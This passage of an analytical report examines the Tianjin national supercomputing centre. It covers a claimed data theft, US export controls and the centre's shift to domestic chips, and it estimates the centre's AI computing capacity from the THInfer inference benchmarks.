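That is a continuous 5 gigabits per second or so, or about 55 terabytes a day. A large computing centre may have connections that fast, but its staff would have had to overlook the traffic for half a year. Hofer thought that 10 petabytes might be most of the data the centre stored. The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of the claimed total, so they cannot confirm it. A theft one hundredth the size would have needed only about 50 megabits per second, roughly the speed of home broadband, and would still have been a serious loss.

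China's science ministry and internet regulator had not commented publicly by the time of the April reports. Fliegerfaust found no warning on the centre's notices page on 10 April, but the newest notice there dated from June 2023, so a warning would probably not have been posted there in any case. After speaking to the claimant, Hofer leaned towards thinking the operation was real, but stressed that he had no irrefutable proof. No later finding has settled the question.

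Someone probably obtained files from the centre, though much less than 10 petabytes. If the samples are genuine, they are the best public evidence that weapons designers use its machines. But they concern conventional munitions and aircraft, so they do not confirm the 2015 nuclear finding. FlamingChina also advertised "fusion simulation" files, but the centre's documented fusion work is on reactors for generating power.

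### How the 2022 rule reaches chips made abroad

In October 2022 the Bureau tightened the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the Tianjin centre, NUDT and six other national supercomputing centres. The Tianjin centre's entry now carried a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The entry cites only the notices of 2015 and 2022, so the case-by-case policy must have lasted until 2022.

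The larger change was a wider foreign direct product rule, which extends US licence requirements to some goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Pillsbury compared it to the rule that already applied to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Suppose that NUDT designs a processor and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. No American company sells anything to NUDT, but the factory needs a US licence if two conditions hold:

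- The chip is a direct product of certain American software or technology. It also qualifies if the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, is itself a product of such technology.
- The seller knows that one of the 28 organisations is a party to the deal, or that the chip will go into equipment that one of them makes or orders.

Advanced chip factories around the world use American design software and machinery, so the first condition covers most of the chips a supercomputer designer would want. The Bureau explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology "are not produced in the United States", so ordinary export controls had little effect. The rule took effect on 21 October 2022.

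A separate provision covers any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. The Bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Tianhe-1A is far below the threshold. A machine with 256 MT-3000 chips per cabinet would cross it at about 34 cabinets. Exporters need a licence even for many ordinary chips if they know the buyer will use them in such a machine, and the exception for replacement parts does not apply. The provision would therefore probably still apply to the full Tianhe new-generation system if the centre left the Entity List.

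Manufacturing in China only partly avoids the problem, because the same rule restricts supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including processors at the 14- and 16-nanometre generations or smaller. NUDT can still design its own chips, but the rule makes them harder to produce on a large scale, both in China and abroad.

### Access to Intel and Nvidia parts

The listing came more than four years after the centre had acquired Tianhe-1A's American chips, so it mainly affected later machines. Training slides from 2021 or later show that the centre still offered users several Intel clusters and some GPU nodes. The centre may have obtained this equipment legally, either by buying it before 2015 or through a supplier that had a licence under the case-by-case policy. Resellers could also have supplied it without a licence, but there is no clear public evidence that they did.

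SpyCloud found a pirated copy of FEKO, an American company's program for simulating radio waves and radar, in the folder on flying-wing aircraft. If the file is genuine, someone using the centre's systems, possibly a client, bypassed the software's licensing. They may have done so to avoid US controls or simply to save money.

### The turn to NUDT processors

The clearest case of substitution is Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which used Intel CPUs and Xeon Phi accelerators. Intel said in 2015 that the Commerce Department had refused it a licence to supply more chips for Chinese supercomputers. NUDT replaced the accelerators with its own design, the Matrix-2000, and kept Intel CPUs. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, entered the TOP500 in June 2018 with 61.4 petaflops on LINPACK, up from 33.9, and a peak of about 100.7. Both versions reached slightly over 60 per cent of their peak, so on this benchmark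 NUDT's accelerators were about as efficient as Intel's.

NUDT had been designing its own chips for years before the controls, and Tianhe-1A already contained some of them in 2010. But Tianhe-2 still got most of its speed from Intel processors. NUDT wanted independence but kept buying American parts while it could, which suggests that the controls changed the timing and scale of its switch to its own chips more than the direction. In Tianjin, NUDT went further with the MT-3000, which replaced the CPUs as well.

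In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) listed seven more organisations, including four supercomputing centres and the Chinese chip designer Tianjin Phytium Information Technology. Phytium also trades as Feiteng, the name of the processors in the Tianjin centre's 3F system, so the listing probably affected one of the centre's suppliers. Some accounts name the centre as a co-founder of Phytium. The US entry gives the company an address in the Binhai New Area, the centre's district, which fits those accounts but does not confirm them.

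China's foreign ministry condemned the 2021 listings and promised to protect Chinese companies. China has responded in practice with more domestic hardware. The Shenzhen centre, one of the four listed that year, houses LineShine, the current leader of the TOP500. According to Dongarra, its hardware development began in 2023, after the wider rule had taken effect. The controls did not prevent the machine from being built, though they may have delayed it or raised its cost.

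### Secrecy and foreign collaboration

Being on the Entity List does not by itself make a centre hide its results. Guangzhou published Tianhe-2A's speed three years after its listing, and Shenzhen published LineShine's five years after. China's general withdrawal from the TOP500 coincided with later US listings, and the 2022 rule gave centres another motive for secrecy. That rule depends on what a seller knows, so a centre that names its chips and their manufacturer could expose the manufacturer to American penalties. This risk may be one more reason so little is public about the Tianjin machine.

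The effect on foreign collaboration is the hardest to measure. Scientific contact with China has continued. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged US defence funding or support and involved Chinese partners, though this figure covers all of China. Dongarra, who works at the University of Tennessee, published a technical report on LineShine despite the Shenzhen centre's listing.

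Work with the Tianjin centre is legally possible on the same terms, as long as nobody sends it controlled equipment, software or unpublished technical information. In practice, that condition is hard for a university to enforce. The University of Georgia's *Export Control* page reproduces the Entity List entries for NUDT and the Guangzhou centre, and a researcher who sees a prospective partner listed there may well drop a project that the law would have allowed.

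## How much AI computing does the centre provide?

The Tianjin centre provides a modest amount of AI computing by Chinese standards. A dedicated AI system unveiled in May 2026 probably runs at about one exaflop, or 0.05 per cent of the national total. The centre's MT-3000 machine can also run language models, though there is little evidence that clients use it for this. At its reported full size, it might match 5,000 to 10,000 older Nvidia GPUs at generating text.

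### Models and services

The centre launched its own language model, Tianhe Tianyuan (天河天元), on 19 May 2023. It said the model had processed about 350 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training (Ma, Liu and Yang, 2023, *China unveils supercomputer-powered rival to ChatGPT*). The text included Chinese novels, ancient literature, news and specialist material on law, healthcare and traditional Chinese medicine. The article credits domestic computing platforms but does not name the chips or give the number of parameters (the values that a model learns).

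By a rough calculation, this could have taken little hardware. Training needs about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters would have needed 1.5 × 10^22 operations. A thousand MT-3000s at 30 per cent of their FP16 peak could do that in 17 or 18 days. The parameter count and the efficiency are guesses, and Tianyuan may have been larger, but the launch is not evidence of a large AI system. There are no clear public figures for its use either.

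By early 2025 the centre was also offering models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its wholly owned subsidiary, Tianjin Tianhe Computer Technology, which operates the Tianhe supercomputers, finished adapting them to its cloud platform on 9 February and planned to open the service in March, according to TEDA's *Tianhe Introduces DeepSeek Model*. Clients could use the models to build specialised models or applications. The subsidiary also launched a server with DeepSeek installed and entirely Chinese hardware and software. TEDA named no clients or chips. A server that a client buys and runs on its own premises does not add to the centre's capacity.

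Clients can also rent computing time. The centre's training slides describe cloud and big-data services alongside supercomputing, and they list GPU nodes among its resources, which is the clearest evidence that clients can rent accelerators.

In June 2026 the centre started building Wenqu Xingyuan, a "training ground" for AI in science, as the city's public radio station reported in *天河“文曲星元”科学智能（AI4S）训练场启动建设* (天津广播, 2026). The station said the facility already supported AI work on disease targets, drug screening, new materials, climate prediction and nuclear fusion. Construction had only just begun, so the name probably covers projects that the centre was already hosting.

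The most recent usage figures come from 天津广播's *天河AI算力赋能各行各业* (2026), an October report whose title refers to "Tianhe AI computing power". The centre had more than 10,000 users and ran over 20,000 tasks a day. But the centre's website gives almost the same numbers for all its work, including simulation, so they do not measure AI use. The number of tasks also does not show how much computing was done, because a task could be a short test or a simulation that runs for weeks.

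The station also claimed that Tianhe cuts the time needed to develop a new drug from ten years to one or two, and raises efficiency by "more than 50 per cent". That would be a time saving of 80 to 90 per cent, but clinical trials alone usually take years. The claim is more plausible for the early search for promising compounds.

### The Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei computing network

The centre launched a regional computing network in April 2024 to share computing power among Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei. Yang (2024) reported in *High-speed network opens in N China* that the centre planned to invest 500 million yuan that year and expected 1 billion the next. Meng Xiangfei, the centre's Party secretary, said various organisations and companies would provide the money. More than 30 state-owned enterprises became partners, and the centre also set up a generative AI alliance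 at the launch. But the two companies that described their work with Tianhe used it for mineral exploration and offshore engineering.

The centre's published capacity target was "200 quintillion to 300 quintillion petaflops", which is impossible. The likely cause is a mistranslation of the Chinese unit 百亿亿, which means one quintillion (10^18) but which translators can easily turn into 100 quintillion. If so, the centre wanted two to three exaflops in total, including at least one for simulation and at least one for AI, as well as at least one exabyte (10^18 bytes) of data capacity.

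Two years later, on 29 May 2026, the organisers of an AI meeting at a trade fair in Tianjin unveiled a platform that combines the same three parts: the centre's Tianhe-3, a Chinese-made AI computing system and a large data store, according to GMT8 Press' *Tianjin releases Ultra-Intelligence Number Three Hundred Billion Trillion-Level Fusion Device Platform* (2026). The title seems to contain the same mistranslated unit, three times over. If so, the AI system runs at about one exaflop, and the platform is probably the main result of the 2024 plan.

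The news item is weak evidence because it is short, badly translated, and does not identify the AI chips or give the precision of the arithmetic. AI suppliers usually quote FP16 figures, so an exaflop of AI computing is much less than an exaflop on LINPACK. The item does support placing Tianhe-3 in Tianjin rather than Guangzhou.

It is unclear how much of the planned 1.5 billion yuan the partners spent. According to 天津广播, 60 per cent of the centre's clients come from Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, and these clients account for 80 per cent of the nearly 90 billion yuan in economic benefits that the centre claims. There is no comparable figure from before 2024, so these shares are not evidence that the network brought in new users.

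In July 2024 Tianjin's government set a target of more than 10 exaflops of AI computing by 2026, the electronics news site Laoyaoba reported. It also wanted over 60 per cent of the chips in the city's computing centres to be Chinese. In December 2026 the city's dispatch platform, which monitors more than 40 computing providers and matches them with buyers, counted just over 6 exaflops, according to Tianjin Daily's *天津“算力超市”多点布局，一个入口撬动全国算力* (2026). Either the city is well short of its target or the platform does not cover every provider. The centre's new AI system would make up about a sixth of the platform's total, if the platform includes it. The platform had arranged only about 80 sales of computing power.

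The centre may soon do more research on AI systems. Economic Information Daily's *打造立足北方、服务全国的“算力大世界”* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the head of a Tianjin high-tech zone described plans for a laboratory that would combine supercomputing with AI and be run jointly with the centre and the computer maker Sugon.

### The national supercomputing network is a separate body

The national supercomputing network, also called the supercomputing internet, is easy to confuse with the centre because its platform is in the same district. A Sugon company operates it. The network sells computing time from more than 30 centres in 14 provinces, which together have over 3.5 million CPU cores and 250,000 GPUs, according to Tianjin Daily. Its core node is in Zhengzhou, about 600 kilometres away. The number of Chinese-made AI chips there doubled to 60,000 in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China activates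 its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026).

In December 2025 this network, not the centre, unveiled an AI agent for scientific computing in Tianjin. A researcher describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into steps, finds computers to run them, starts the simulation software, analyses the results and writes a report. According to Xinhua's *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025), it cuts a day's work to about an hour and covers nearly 100 common kinds of task. The network's chips count towards the centre's capacity only if the centre owns them.

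### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

A language model first processes all the tokens in the prompt together. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the processor has to read essentially all the model's parameters from memory.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at FP16, which uses two bytes per parameter. An MT-3000 reads about 120 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model 8.6 times a second, which limits a single user to eight or nine tokens per second. The chip's FP16 peak of 32.4 teraflops would allow about 2,300, so more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Nvidia's A800, a version of its A100 GPU made for the Chinese market, reads 1,935 gigabytes per second and could give the same user up to 138 tokens per second.

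Operators reduce the waste by batching, or serving many users at once, so that each parameter read from memory is used for all of them. An MT-3000 would need a batch of about 270 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 160 for an A800. But batching does not reduce reads of each user's own cache of intermediate results, which the processor must read again for every token. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this cache grows by half a megabyte with each token. Processing the prompt is much less of a problem, because a single pass through the parameters handles hundreds of tokens.

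### The THInfer experiment

Lu and colleagues, at Beihang University in Beijing, wrote a program called THInfer to get around these limits and published their results in May 2026. THInfer divides the MT-3000s into three groups. One group processes prompts, another stores the resulting caches, and a third generates the answers. If the storage fills up, the first group pauses so that the system does not run out of memory. THInfer also combines small steps of the calculation so that intermediate results can stay in the chip's fast memory instead of going to main memory and back.

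The researchers tested Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023. They compared ten MT-3000s with one A800 because ten of the Chinese chips have about the same FP16 peak (324 teraflops against 312), though only 62 per cent of the A800's bandwidth. The prompts were artificial and either 512 or 1,024 tokens long, and each answer was 128 tokens.

| Parameters (billions) | Prompt length (tokens) | Ten MT-3000s (tokens per second) | One A800 (tokens per second) | MT-3000s equal to one A800 |
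|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 512 | 975 | 584 | 6 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 570 | 310 | 5 |
| 13 | 512 | 301 | 345 | 11 |
| 13 | 1,024 | 211 | 184 | 9 |
| 30 | 512 | 105 | 116 | 11 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 61 | 60 | 10 |

With the shorter prompts, one A800 did the work of about 6 to 11 MT-3000s. The MT-3000s did better with longer prompts, as expected, because reading a prompt depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth.

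The comparison probably overstates how well the MT-3000 performs against the A800. The A800 ran DeepSpeed, a general-purpose program, while the MT-3000s ran software written for them. At 584 tokens per second, the A800 was using only about 13 per cent of its peak, counting the work of reading the prompts. Lu and colleagues credit vLLM, another program for GPUs, with raising throughput two to four times, but they did not test it. Part of vLLM's advantage comes from handling requests of different lengths, so the gain might have been smaller here, where all the prompts in a test had the same length. Even doubling the A800's throughput would have put it ahead in every row of the table.

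The researchers also reported that a 70-billion-parameter model ran on the MT-3000s but failed on the GPUs. The failure was due to memory size, not speed. The model needs 140 gigabytes at FP16, and the A800 in the test had 80. A second A800 would have provided enough memory for the model and some for the caches.

Another reason for caution is that the results scale almost exactly in proportion to the number of chips. For the 7-billion-parameter model and 512-token prompts, the published figures work out at about 97.5 tokens per second per MT-3000 with 8, 10, 16 or 18 chips. Running separate copies of the model could produce this pattern, but measured results usually vary more. The researchers may have calculated some of the totals from a smaller run.

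THInfer shows that the MT-3000 can run language models at a useful speed, but only after extensive specialist work. On three chips, the 7-billion-parameter model produced about one token per second without the researchers' optimisations and 321 with all of them. The program has roughly 10,000 lines of code, including hand-written instructions for the processor. A company that wants to run a newer model would have to adapt this code or pay someone to do it, whereas ready-made software exists for Nvidia's GPUs. This is a serious disadvantage for a centre that rents computing time to ordinary businesses.

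### What the whole machine would be worth

These results can be used to estimate how many A800s would match the full Tianhe new-generation system. The estimate assumes that the machine has 110,000 nodes with one MT-3000 each, as its users' node count suggests, that they are all in Tianjin, and that the centre could free all of them for AI. It also assumes that the work can be split among many independent copies of a model, so that adding chips does not reduce efficiency any further.

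| Basis of comparison | MT-3000s per A800 | A800s equal to 110,000 MT-3000s |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak | 9.6 | 11,400 |
| Memory bandwidth | 16.1 | 6,800 |
| Test with 7 billion parameters, 512-token prompts | 6.0 | 18,400 |
| Test with 13 billion parameters, 512-token prompts | 11.5 | 9,600 |
| The same 13-billion test, if better software doubled the A800's speed | 22.9 | 4,800 |

The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is the outlier, and such small models are the least demanding use of a supercomputer. A range of 5,000 to 10,000 A800s is more realistic for generating text, but even that depends on the machine's size, which is uncertain. The 8,192 nodes in the largest documented run would match only about 850 A800s in peak performance, or 510 in bandwidth.

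The machine's power use is another drawback. Each MT-3000 draws about 256 watts, and Nvidia rates the A800 card at 300, so doing one A800's work with 6 to 11 MT-3000s would take about five to ten times as much power. The centre has a reason to accept the higher power use, because US controls make it hard to buy Nvidia's chips, but it could also buy newer Chinese accelerators.

Huawei has already installed one such system in Tianjin's Wuqing district, an Atlas 900 supernode of 384 AI chips that work as a single computer, according to 张 (2026), in *深耕根技术 跃升智能化 华为重磅亮相2026世界智能产业博览会*. It has a peak of 307 petaflops. All 110,000 MT-3000s would have an FP16 peak of about 3,560 petaflops, equal to fewer than twelve of these supernodes, or some 4,500 Huawei chips. A few rooms of current Chinese hardware could therefore replace, for AI work, what may be one of the country's largest supercomputers.

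China's total AI computing capacity was 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026, according to the news site 环球网. The MT-3000 machine and the new AI system would together make up about a quarter of 1 per cent of this, even if the centre used both only for AI. Three months earlier, the national total was 1.59 million petaflops, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the country added more than sixty times the two systems' combined capacity in those three months.

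The centre's actual contribution is almost certainly smaller. It has not disclosed what share of its computing time or revenue comes from AI, how many accelerators it rents out or how many MT-3000 nodes it sets aside for AI clients. The best evidence comes from Lu and colleagues. They had good reason to present the machine as suitable for language models, yet they wrote that its applications were still largely confined to traditional scientific computing and that deep learning programs used its hardware poorly.
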